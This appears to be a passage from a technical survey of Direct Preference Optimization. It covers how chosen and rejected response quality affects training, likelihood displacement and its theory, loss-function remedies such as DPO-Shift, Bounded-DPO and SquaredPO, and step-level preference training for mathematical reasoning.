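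The choice of benchmark also matters. The quality of the chosen response had its largest effect on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares whole answers. A reward model that picks the best of five responses is likely to select for much the same things as that judge. AlpacaEval 2 counts for one eleventh of Geng's average, and most of the other tests measure only whether the answer is right. On the four such tests in the UltraFeedback experiment, improving the chosen response had a modest advantage over worsening the rejected one.

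The training methods also differed. Pan and colleagues used plain DPO with the same settings for every data set and made two passes through the data. Geng and colleagues made one pass through theirs, tuned the settings for each data set, and divided each response's log-ratio by its length, with β at 5 or 10. The chosen responses in their best data set averaged 709 tokens, so a β of 5 corresponds to about 0.007 in plain DPO, less than a tenth of Pan's value. A smaller β ties the model less closely to its starting point and leaves it more room to go beyond the chosen responses. When Geng and colleagues compared chosen quality, they also used only the best-performing rejected partner for each chosen model, which could hide differences that a fixed partner would show.

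A later result fits neither account well. Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model on pairs from several combinations of a large and a small model, such as Qwen3 32B responses chosen over Qwen3 0.6B responses. Both accounts would predict improvement, because the chosen responses were strong and the gap was wide. Yet the average benchmark score fell by 0.14 points, whereas the original data, built with many models and a judge, raised it by 4.80. The researchers attribute the failure to stylistic differences between the two models in each pair. Drawing responses from nine models instead of two, still without judging individual responses, improved the results for three of the four models they tried. For Gemma 2 2B, the average gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points. The content of the responses evidently matters in ways that average quality and the average gap don't capture.

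### An experiment that would decide

A decisive test would vary chosen quality and the gap independently, with the starting model's own answers scored on the same scale. Starting again from Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a researcher could select chosen responses below, at and well above the model's own level. Each group would then need two sets of rejected responses, one with a gap of about 0.3 points on GPT-4o's scale and one with a gap of about 0.8. All six data sets should use the same prompts, draw on the same mix of models and have similar lengths. The two accounts make different predictions:

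| Change | Chosen quality decides (Pan) | The gap decides (Geng) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen responses from below the model's level to equal | Large gain | Gain |
| Chosen responses from equal to well above | Large gain | Little or none |
| Gap from 0.3 to 0.8, same chosen responses | Small gain | Large gain |

Each data set would need several seeds and equal tuning, with both plain and length-normalized DPO. AlpacaEval 2 results should be kept separate from those on other benchmarks. If the quality of the chosen response mattered more on AlpacaEval 2 and the quality gap between the two responses mattered more elsewhere, both groups would have been right about what they measured.

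The three-response example suggests another comparison, which neither group made. It would pair the same chosen responses with two sets of rejected responses that have the same average score. One set would contain mistakes that the starting model often makes, and the other would contain equally serious mistakes that it almost never makes. Since chosen quality and the gap would be identical, both accounts predict the same result from the two sets, whereas the DPO formula predicts that training on the first set will remove more of the model's actual mistakes.

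## Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never": pairs that are too alike

A preference pair can do harm if its two responses are too similar, even when the chosen one is good and the rejected one is clearly worse, because lowering the probability of the rejected response can also lower that of the chosen one. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues produced this effect, called likelihood displacement, with a single prompt and one-word answers. In some of their runs, the lost probability went to a word that meant the opposite of the chosen one.

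### One prompt and two words

The prompts came from Persona, a data set of statements that a model has to agree or disagree with in a single token. Razin and colleagues picked a chosen and a rejected token, such as "No" and "Never". They first trained each model for one pass to imitate the chosen tokens, as developers commonly do before DPO, and then ran DPO on one randomly selected prompt. The table gives averages over ten runs with different prompts. The "lowest" column shows how far the chosen token's probability fell during training.

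| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token at start | Lowest | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 | 0.27 | variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | a variant of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.77 | variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | variants of "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
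| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 | variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | variants of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

When the two words were opposites, the probability went to variants of the chosen word, such as lowercase "yes" or "Yes" with a space before it. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign because the model still gives the preferred answer. They call it catastrophic when words with the opposite meaning gain probability, which often happened when the two words meant nearly the same thing.

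Earlier papers had blamed displacement on limits in the model's capacity, on interference between many examples or tokens, or on the imitation stage before DPO. The first two explanations are unlikely for a single prompt with one-token answers. Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models that had skipped the imitation stage, and with IPO, a variant of DPO with a differently shaped loss. The setting is artificial, since models are normally trained on many prompts, and the figures show the low point of each run, which may not be where it ended.

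### Why the chosen word can lose probability

A language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. If each logit were a separate parameter, a DPO step on "No" over "Never" would raise the logit of "No", lower that of "Never" by the same amount and leave the others unchanged. This would always make "No" more probable.

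Real models don't store logits separately. The network turns the text so far into a hidden vector h, and the logit of a token z is the inner product of h with that token's output vector, w(z). All the logits therefore depend on the same h. If we train only h, a DPO step moves it in the direction w(No) − w(Never), and the logit of each token z changes in proportion to

⟨ w(z), w(No) − w(Never) ⟩

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, each with an output vector of two numbers. One could read the first number as how strongly a word denies something, and the second as marking it as an answer. The step's direction is (1, 1) − (2, 1) = (−1, 0). The table shows the effect if the three words start out equally probable and h moves by exactly this vector.

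| Word | Output vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 1) | −1 | 33.3% | 4.7% |
| Never | (2, 1) | −2 | 33.3% | 1.7% |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +2 | 33.3% | 93.6% |

The logit of "No" now exceeds that of "Never" by 1, so the margin has grown and the DPO loss has fallen, but "Yes" has taken nearly all the probability. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, and subtracting one from the other removes the shared part. This leaves a direction from "Never" to the less negative "No", which also leads towards "Yes".

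With "No" chosen over "Yes", the direction is (3, 0) and the logits change by +3 for "No", +6 for "Never" and −6 for "Yes". A full step again leaves "No" at about 5%, but "Never" now has the other 95%, so the model still answers in the negative. The three models showed the same benign pattern with "Yes" chosen over "No".

Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this result. The chosen token's log-probability falls faster when its output vector has a larger inner product with the rejected token's, and when the output vectors of other likely tokens align more closely with the chosen vector minus the rejected one. Tokens whose output vectors point in the direction of that difference gain the most. The proof treats the hidden vectors as free parameters, whereas in a real network they depend on weights that all texts share.

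The output vectors are trainable too, and training them counteracts the fall. If h stays fixed and only the output vectors change, the logit of "No" rises, the logit of "Never" falls by the same amount, and the others don't change, as if each logit were a separate parameter. Yuan and colleagues proved that the probability of a one-token chosen response always rises in this setting. They also saw it rise when they trained GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model, to label tweets "Positive" or "Negative". Training a full network changes both h and the output vectors, so the outcome depends on the words and on which change has more effect.

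### A similarity score for whole responses

In longer responses the model computes a new hidden vector before each token, and displacement also depends on how similar these vectors are in the two responses. Razin and colleagues turned this into a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

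CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

If H⁺ is (3, 1) and H⁻ is (4, 1), the score is 13 − 10 = 3. If H⁻ is (1, 3) instead, the score is 6 − 10 = −4. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The formula resembles the one for a single DPO step on the chosen response, with hidden vectors in place of gradients and the sign reversed. The score simplifies the theory, which multiplies each inner product by a coefficient that depends on the model's predictions. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive in practice and set them all to 1.

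To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest. They ran DPO on each group separately. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and the order of the five groups by score exactly matched their order by this loss. But in the low-scoring groups, the chosen responses became more probable.

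Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. When the researchers grouped the pairs by edit distance, the chosen responses gained probability in almost every group, possibly because edit distance measures only differences in wording. "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, this isn't something I'll assist with" are far apart by edit distance, but a model may represent them similarly. CHES depends on the model, so a pair can be risky for one model and harmless for another.

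The score cannot distinguish between pairs of one-token answers. H⁺ and H⁻ are the same vector for these answers, so "No" over "Never" and "No" over "Yes" both score zero, and they differ only in their output vectors. The score also depends on length. The inner products between hidden vectors are nearly always positive (over 99% of them for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms. High-scoring pairs often had the longer response on the rejected side, which may explain part of the score's success.

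### Training a model to refuse, and getting compliance

Displacement did practical damage when Razin and colleagues trained two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests. Both models already refused most of them. For each unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench dataset, the model wrote two responses, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. When both responses were of the same type, a reward model picked the better one.

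After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training prompts, down from 74.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and the rates on held-out prompts fell similarly. The training data contained no pair in which a compliant answer was preferred to a refusal.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. These pairs are longer versions of "No" over "Never". Lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowered the probability of the similar, preferred one. Since probabilities add up to 1, other responses had to gain, and many of those were compliant. The theory doesn't predict which long responses will gain. Razin and colleagues studied refusals partly because they make it easy to tell whether the displacement did harm.

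Training only on pairs with two compliant responses also lowered the refusal rate, which fits this account less neatly. The chosen responses that lost probability were themselves compliant, so refusals could have become more likely instead. Perhaps the probability went to other compliant responses, but the experiment doesn't settle this.

Razin and colleagues repaired the training by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate. Training on all the pairs with an added supervised term, which rewards the model for imitating the chosen response, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. The filter mostly removed pairs with two responses of the same type. In this case a developer could have found many of those pairs from the judge's labels alone, so CHES should be most useful where no such labels exist.

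Filtering worked when it kept no more than 15% of the pairs, but the refusal rate fell again when it kept more. Losing 85% of the data may be acceptable when the aim is as simple as refusing, but it would be a serious loss in general training, where near-miss rejected responses can be valuable. Razin and colleagues also expect displacement to be harmless in much general training, because DPO often improves models there.

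### Competing explanations

The idea that similar pairs cause displacement is older than CHES. Pal and colleagues reported in 2024 that chosen responses lost probability when the edit distance within pairs was small. Yuan and colleagues explained the effect token by token. Suppose the responses to a cheerful tweet are "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment", and the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.8 after "Negative". The push on a token's logit is 1 minus its probability, so the chosen response pushes the logit for "sentiment" up by 0.1 and the rejected one pushes it down by 0.2. If the two contexts are similar enough for both pushes to act on the same parameters, "sentiment" becomes less probable after "Positive" too.

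The effect should therefore grow with the amount of shared text after the first difference. Yuan and colleagues confirmed this with GPT-2 small. The chosen response gained probability when the label was a single token, lost some when one more word followed, and lost more when the ending was "sentiment based on my judgement". Step-level training contrasts single steps after a common opening, so its pairs can share little text after they diverge. The template pairs in this experiment are unusual, because most pairs in general data sets differ in wording almost throughout. That may be why edit distance predicted so little on UltraFeedback.

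Yuan and colleagues' broader explanation is gradient entanglement. A small DPO step raises the chosen response's log-probability only if ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is below ‖g⁺‖², and lowers the rejected response's only if ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is below ‖g⁻‖², where g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Suppose ‖g⁺‖² is 4, ‖g⁻‖² is 9 and the inner product is 5. In units of the step size, the chosen log-probability changes by 4 − 5 = −1 and the rejected one by 5 − 9 = −4, so both fall while the margin grows by 3. If the squared lengths were swapped, both would rise. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was longer, which would explain why both log-probabilities usually fall.

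For small steps, this condition holds for any network and any pair, but it is close to a restatement of displacement because it doesn't identify the pairs whose gradients will align. CHES is one way to find them from the hidden vectors. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured the inner products directly for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and found that 71.4% were positive on UltraFeedback's test pairs. A positive inner product reduces the chosen response's gain in probability, but the response loses probability only if the inner product exceeds ‖g⁺‖². *DPO-Shift* also reports pairs in the data set that were almost or completely identical. In one, both the chosen and the rejected response were "Female.", so plain DPO could learn nothing from it.

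Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, start instead from how improbable the rejected response already is. Lowering one token's probability raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to their own probabilities, so the most probable token gains most. They call this the squeezing effect. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, and we take one step of size 1 to push down C. The probabilities become 90.2%, 8.8% and 1.0%, so B also falls, although the step penalized only C. If we push down A instead, B rises to 19.8% and C to 6.0%.

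Responses from other models tend to be improbable under the model in training, so squeezing would explain why DPO often works worse on them. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs on such data, every response they tracked became less probable. They suggest that the lost probability went to whatever the model was already most likely to produce, which could make it repeat phrases. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, similarly links squeezing to rejected responses that the model easily classifies as wrong.

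Razin and colleagues object that earlier theories, including this one, cover simpler settings, such as linear models or responses that differ in one token. Ren and Sutherland think the two sets of conclusions agree, but the explanations predict trouble in different places. Squeezing is worst when the rejected response is improbable, whereas the refusal pairs were on-policy and both responses were typical of the model. Squeezing alone also can't explain "No" over "Never". When both tokens follow exactly the same text, pushing the chosen token up cancels the effect that pushing the rejected token down has on all the other logits. Similarity explains both cases better, while squeezing may matter more for data written by other models.

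Another explanation is the shape of the loss. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking DPO* that the rejected response dominates it. In one of their examples, the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Raising the chosen response to 1 would add only log(1/0.4) ≈ 0.9 to the margin, before multiplying by β. Cutting the rejected response to 0.001 adds log(100) ≈ 4.6, and further cuts add more without limit. A model that made this cut could halve the chosen response's probability and still widen the margin considerably.

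Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) made the same point in *3D-Properties*, using gradients with respect to the probabilities themselves. The gradient for the rejected response is π(y⁺|x)/π(y⁻|x) times as large as the one for the chosen response. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected response 0.001, it is 400 times as large. In a toy network with four prompts and ten possible responses, the chosen responses first gained probability and later lost it, while responses that appeared in no pair gained probability.

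The dominance of the rejected response explains why DPO allows the chosen response's probability to fall, but not why it falls. For any given probability of the rejected response, the loss is lower when the chosen response is more probable. Something has to link the two responses, and Yan and colleagues attribute the link to shared tokens and patterns, so this account also depends on similarity.

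Two recent papers focus on the responses that are missing from the data. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to DPO's scores, which aren't normalized to account for unseen responses. The second paper concerns the objective behind DPO. Rafailov's team derived DPO from an objective that rewards good responses and penalizes distance from the reference model over all possible responses. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), Pipano, Sabach and colleagues proved that the same loss also follows from an objective that measures this distance only on responses in the data. Under that objective, the best model gives each of those responses at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its original probability, provided that some response outside the data has at least as high a reward. The DPO loss therefore allows this kind of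 solution, but the proof, like the dominance argument, doesn't show which solution training will reach.

### Losses that limit the rejected response

Most proposed remedies leave the data alone and give the chosen response more influence relative to the rejected one. Yuan and colleagues' analysis makes it possible to compare them. Suppose a loss gives the chosen gradient k times the weight of the rejected gradient. After a small step, the chosen response gains if

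⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ < k · ‖g⁺‖²

and the rejected response loses if

k · ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ < ‖g⁻‖²

Plain DPO has k = 1. With the numbers from the earlier example (4, 9 and 5), any k between 1.25 and 1.8 would make the chosen response gain and the rejected one lose. Raising k above 1.8 would make both gain.

The oldest remedy adds the imitation loss on the chosen response, multiplied by a constant α. DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the margin once the chosen response falls below its starting probability. DPO-Shift, from Yang and colleagues, multiplies the rejected response's score by a factor f below 1. Bounded-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture of its current and original values. In the table, r⁺ and r⁻ are the DPO scores of the chosen and rejected responses, λ is a setting that differs between methods, and the values of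 k follow from the formulas.

| Method | Change to the DPO loss | Weight ratio k |
|---|---|---|
| Added imitation term | adds α · (−log π(y⁺∣x)) | 21 at the start with β = 0.1 and α = 1, then rising |
| DPO-Positive | subtracts λ · max(0, −r⁺) from the margin | 1, or 1 + λ when r⁺ is below zero |
| DPO-Shift | uses r⁺ − f · r⁻ as the margin | 1/f |
| Bounded-DPO | replaces π(y⁻∣x) with λ · π(y⁻∣x) + (1 − λ) · π₀(y⁻∣x) | 1/λ at the start, rising as y⁻ loses probability |

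The imitation term is the crudest of these. Its weight stays constant while the DPO gradient shrinks as the margin grows, so imitation makes up a growing share of the update. When Cho and colleagues trained a small Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, the loss with this term pushed the probability of the chosen responses towards 1 and moved the model far from the reference model. DPO-Positive kept the model much closer to the reference. But its penalty is zero while the chosen response is at or above its starting probability, and in a toy test with four prompts, DPO-Positive barely raised the probability of one of the chosen responses.

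Bounded-DPO limits how much a model can increase the margin by suppressing the rejected response. With λ at 0.5, the mixture never falls below half of the rejected response's original probability, so suppression can add at most log 2 ≈ 0.7 to the margin (before multiplying by β). Any further increase has to come from the chosen response. The chosen response also keeps at least half of its original probability if the loss on the pair is no higher than at the start. This is because the ratio of π(y⁺|x) to the mixture is then no lower than the original ratio of the two responses' probabilities, and the mixture is at least half the rejected response's original probability. Training on many pairs doesn't guarantee this for each one, since the loss on some pairs can rise while the average falls.

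Cho and colleagues compared three of the remedies with plain DPO on Qwen2.5 models, using IFEval (following instructions) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| Added imitation term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

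Bounded-DPO came first in all three columns, but each configuration was run only once, and most of the differences are smaller than two points. The other two remedies each did worse than plain DPO on one of the tests, so preventing displacement doesn't reliably improve a model.

The results for DPO-Shift show the drawback of a larger k. As f decreased, the chosen responses became more probable, but the model ranked fewer test pairs correctly. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, Llama 3 8B scored 6.51 with plain DPO, 6.74 with f at 0.9 and 6.12 with f at 0.5. Only seven of the 16 settings that Yang and colleagues tried beat plain DPO on this model, and only three did on Qwen 2 7B. The perplexity of the chosen test responses, which is higher when the model gives them less probability, was 4.5 with f at 0.95 and 19.0 with plain DPO. This difference confirms that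 the method limits displacement, but not that it improves the answers. With f at 1.05, which gives the rejected response more weight than DPO does, the model soon produced unreadable text.

Pipano and colleagues changed the penalty for moving away from the reference model. DPO's penalty is based on the function t · log t, where t is a response's current probability divided by its original one. Its minimum is at t = 1/e, which gives the 37% in their proof. They showed that avoiding displaced solutions requires a function whose minimum is at 1 or above, and that the function need not be convex (bowl-shaped), although earlier work had assumed it must be. They chose (log t)²/2, which has its minimum at 1, and called the resulting loss SquaredPO. It replaces the DPO score β · log t with β · (log t)/t.

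Dividing by t magnifies the score of any response that has lost probability. At the paper's β of 0.01, a rejected response that has dropped to 1% of its original probability adds 4.6 to the margin, compared with 0.046 in DPO. At a margin of 4.6, the weight σ(−m) is 0.01, so the pair barely affects the model. A chosen response that drops as far subtracts 4.6, so training pushes strongly to restore its probability.

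Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with those of the untrained model. After one, two and four passes through the data, DPO won 51.8%, 45.0% and 34.7% of the comparisons, while SquaredPO won 50.8%, 50.6% and 51.0%. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. SquaredPO prevented the damage from long training, but its win rate of about 51% is barely an improvement on the untrained model, and DPO did slightly better after a single pass. Chosen responses still lost some probability with SquaredPO, and the researchers proved only that their condition is necessary, not that it is sufficient.

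Researchers also differ in what they count as displacement. *ACPO* (2026), which scales down the rejected response's score in image-and-text models, reports that under DPO the chosen score declined to about +2 while the rejected score fell to −25. At +2, the chosen responses were still more probable than before training. Their probability had fallen only from an earlier peak, which is a milder problem than the one in the refusal experiment.

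The main tests of DPO-Shift, Bounded-DPO and SquaredPO measured general helpfulness, summarization or mathematics, where displacement may be mostly benign. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how these losses would affect a model learning to refuse from pairs of refusals.

### Taking similar pairs out of the DPO loss

A developer can also keep the similar pairs but train on only their chosen responses. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used UltraFeedback's ratings to divide its pairs by the quality gap between the two responses. DPO on 5,000 pairs with large gaps gave better results than on 5,000 with small gaps. Their method, MixDPO, runs DPO on the pairs with larger gaps, then trains the model to imitate the chosen responses in the remaining 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs. MixDPO did better than DPO on three benchmarks that use a language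 model as judge.

Imitation can't cause displacement through the rejected response, because it doesn't use that response. But a small quality gap doesn't make two responses similar, since essays with nothing in common can have the same rating. When ratings are nearly equal, the label is also more likely to be wrong, so Pang and colleagues' result could come from avoiding label noise as much as from avoiding displacement.

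Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, selected pairs whose two responses had nearly the same log-probability under the reference model. On these pairs, their method, ComPO, tries well over a thousand small random changes to the model's output layer instead of computing a gradient. It checks whether each change makes the chosen responses more probable and the rejected ones less probable, then uses the successful changes to decide which direction to move the output layer. A change that makes both less probable counts as a failure, even if the margin between them grows.

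The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores for four starting models. "Without close pairs" means DPO on the remaining pairs only, and the last column is for that same training followed by ComPO on the close pairs.

| Starting model | DPO on all pairs | DPO without close pairs | With ComPO added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 9.71 | 9.41 | 11.66 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 24.14 | 23.89 | 26.17 |
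| Llama-3-8B Base | 4.14 | 4.28 | 5.39 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 32.59 | 32.92 | 35.79 |

Dropping pairs with close log-probabilities made almost no difference, whereas filtering by CHES reversed the outcome of the refusal experiment. The two experiments used different data as well as different filters. Two unrelated texts can have equal log-probabilities, so the log-probability filter probably missed many similar pairs and removed some harmless ones. Chen and colleagues call it an imperfect proxy.

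Training with ComPO on the pairs that the filter removed raised scores by 1.1 to 2.9 points over the models trained without them. But on Arena-Hard, another benchmark with a language model as judge, adding ComPO lowered the Mistral Instruct model's score from 14.2 to 10.5. Part of ComPO's benefit may come from changing only the output layer. This keeps the hidden vectors fixed, and in the "No" over "Never" example, "Yes" became more probable because the hidden vector moved.

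## Wrong solutions that are mostly right

A long solution to a mathematics problem can reach the wrong answer because of a single mistake. If a developer labels solutions by their final answers, the whole solution becomes a rejected response, and DPO lowers the probability of its correct steps along with the faulty one. The problem here is that much of the rejected response is right, whereas with the pairs of refusals it was that the two responses had so much in common.

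### One slip in five steps

A customer buys four pens at 3 dollars each and six notebooks at 5 dollars each, uses a 7-dollar voucher and pays with a 50-dollar note. Her change should be 15 dollars. The rejected solution in the table adds 12 and 30 wrongly in its third step and ends with 25.

The table shows which tokens in this solution become less likely under three kinds of training, counting each word, number and symbol as one token. For whole-response DPO, the chosen solution starts with the notebooks, so the two responses share no opening. For step-level DPO, both responses start with steps 1 and 2, and the chosen one continues with "The total is 12 + 30 = 42." In the last column, the penalty applies only to the wrong number.

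| Rejected solution | Whole-response DPO | Step-level DPO | Faulty span only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12. | all 9 tokens | none | none |
| 2. The notebooks cost 6 × 5 = 30. | all 9 tokens | none | none |
| 3. Together they cost 12 + 30 = 32. | all 9 tokens | all 9 tokens | "32" |
| 4. She then pays 32 − 7 = 25. | all 9 tokens | none | none |
| 5. Her change is 50 − 25 = 25. | all 9 tokens | none | none |

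Whole-response DPO pushes down the probability of 45 tokens to correct one. The wrong token may get more than a forty-fifth of the push, because a token's gradient, 2(1 − p), is larger when its probability p is low. If the wrong token has a probability of 0.1 and the other 44 each have 0.9, the wrong token contributes 1.8 and the others contribute 8.8 in total. About five sixths of the push would still fall on tokens that were not mistakes.

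The amounts in steps 4 and 5 are wrong, but both subtractions are correct given the total in step 3. Penalizing "25" after "32 − 7 =" makes correct subtraction less likely. The model will rarely reach that exact context once it learns to add correctly, but it uses the same parameters to subtract elsewhere.

Other pairs can undo some of this damage. If "4 × 3 = 12" is as common in chosen solutions as in rejected ones, training raises and lowers its probability by roughly equal amounts over the whole data set. The sum "12 + 30 = 32" occurs almost only in rejected solutions, so training still lowers its probability. Whole-response DPO can therefore isolate an error by averaging over many solutions to the same problem, but a data set with one or two pairs per problem has few solutions to average over.

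### Cutting a solution off at the critical step

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) developed a way to build rejected responses so that training penalizes particular steps. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems and solutions in the style of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. They trained DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama 2 7B to imitate these solutions, then collected wrong solutions from the trained models.

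Their measure of a step is its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. It is the change in the probability of reaching the right answer when the model adds that step:

A(step i) = P(success after step i) − P(success after step i − 1)

The probabilities come from sampling many continuations after each step and counting how many reach the correct answer. Suppose the model solves the shopping problem 80% of the time from the start, 82% after step 1, 85% after step 2, and never after the wrong total in step 3. The five advantages are then +0.02, +0.03, −0.85, 0 and 0. Steps 4 and 5 aren't penalized because step 3 had already reduced the chance of a correct answer to zero.

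In most of their experiments, Setlur and colleagues used a simpler procedure adapted from Hwang and colleagues. For each problem, they sampled eight wrong solutions and estimated the chance of success after every step. They cut each solution off after the first step at which the estimate reached its lowest value, then used the shortened solution as the rejected response and a complete correct solution as the chosen one. In the shopping example, the rejected response would keep steps 1 to 3, or 27 of the 45 tokens. Training would then not push down the two subtractions, but it would still push down the first two steps unless the chosen solution opened the same way.

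The estimates counted a step as successful if at least one of five continuations reached the right answer. This makes steps the model can't recover from stand out. If a step lowers the success rate of a single continuation from 0.6 to 0.5, the best-of-five rate falls only from 0.99 to 0.97. If a step lowers the single-continuation rate from 0.1 to 0.01, the best-of-five rate falls from 0.41 to 0.05.

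Imitating the larger models' solutions would have required about eight times as many problems to reach the same accuracy as DPO with these pairs. Training a model to imitate its own correct solutions already had the same effect as doubling the data, so the rejected responses account for roughly a further factor of four. The comparison counts problems and ignores computing time, and sampling continuations after every step of eight solutions per problem takes a lot of computation.

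DPO gave no gain over the starting model when Setlur and colleagues paired correct solutions with complete wrong ones in the standard way. They had to tune β to limit the damage, and even then could not fully avoid it. Picking pairs with the largest edit distance helped somewhat, but still worked less well than cutting solutions off at the critical step. They also found that training on the shortened solutions raised the model's chance of success at every step, while standard DPO raised it only at steps that made no difference to the answer.

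They explain the result with a theorem about an idealized version of the method. Each pair shares an opening and differs in one step. The rejected step comes from the model itself, and a candidate is more likely to become the chosen step the more its advantage exceeds that of the rejected one. DPO on such pairs has the same optimum as a form of reinforcement learning that maximizes

Σ log π(step i | earlier steps) · exp( A(step i) / β )

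averaged over solutions from the starting model. This is imitation with a weight on each step. If the correct total of 42 raises the success rate from 85% to 95%, its advantage is 0.10, and with β at 0.1 its weight is e¹ ≈ 2.7. The wrong total has a weight of e⁻⁸·⁵ ≈ 0.0002. The theorem doesn't cover the simpler procedure exactly, because there the two responses need not share an opening.

Correct solutions can contain bad steps too. In one of the paper's examples, a girl has half of the 100 dollars she needs for a wallet, and the model computes 100 × 2 = 200 before finding the right answer by another route. The advantage estimates picked out this step. When the researchers inserted misleading steps into correct solutions, training on those solutions made the model worse. Per-step DPO then raised that model's accuracy by more than 6 points. On MATH, they also cut correct solutions off at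 their first weak step and used these as additional rejected responses, which lowered the error rate at every data size.

The benefit of per-step DPO also depends on the starting model. In a small test of finding a path through a star-shaped graph, it helped a lot if imitation training had stopped early, but it didn't help a model that had already memorized its training data. Such a model succeeds on the training problems even when it hasn't learned a step, so the estimates no longer identify that step.

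A later method, *GPO* (2025), also concentrates DPO on critical steps and rests on a similar theorem. It scored higher than plain DPO in all seven comparisons, by about 1 to 7 points.

### Step-DPO and injected errors

In *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024), the two responses in every pair share an opening and differ only in the next step, as in the third column of the table. Training on 10,000 such pairs, for fewer than 500 training steps, raised the MATH accuracy of models with over 70 billion parameters by nearly 3 points. One of these models, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, reached 70.8% on MATH and 94.0% on GSM8K. Lai and colleagues also found that correct steps generated by the model itself worked better than steps written by people or GPT-4, because those steps were too unlike the model's own output.

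Step-DPO does not train on the steps after the first mistake, and it used GPT-4 to find that mistake. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) instead rewards every step in the chain, using a process reward model, which scores individual steps. This removes the need for GPT-4 but makes training depend on many step judgments instead of one.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, avoided the search by inserting errors deliberately. They found that about three quarters of the mistakes Qwen2-7B made on MATH were small errors in an otherwise reasonable step, such as a miscalculation, a wrong substitution or a missing term. In their method, RISE, the model introduces an error into a step from one of its own correct solutions by replacing, swapping or deleting a few tokens. The edited step becomes the rejected response and the original becomes the chosen one.

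For the shopping problem, RISE might change "12 + 30 = 42" to "12 + 30 = 32" and leave the rest of the step unchanged. The words before the edit are the same in both responses, so their effects on the loss cancel and the penalty starts at the wrong number, much as in the last column of the table. Pairs this similar can cause likelihood displacement, so Xu and colleagues added an imitation loss that applies whenever a chosen response's probability falls below its original value.

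The experiments used about 9,000 problems from the Step-DPO data, without the solutions. The model attempted each problem five times, and when it produced both right and wrong solutions, one of each formed a pair of complete solutions. Training also used edited pairs, one per problem for Qwen2 models and three for Llama 3.1 models. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
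|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 52.2 |
| Step-DPO | 88.5 | 55.8 |
| Pairs of complete solutions only | 88.3 | 58.2 |
| Edited pairs only | 88.0 | 58.1 |
| Both kinds of pair (RISE) | 88.4 | 59.9 |

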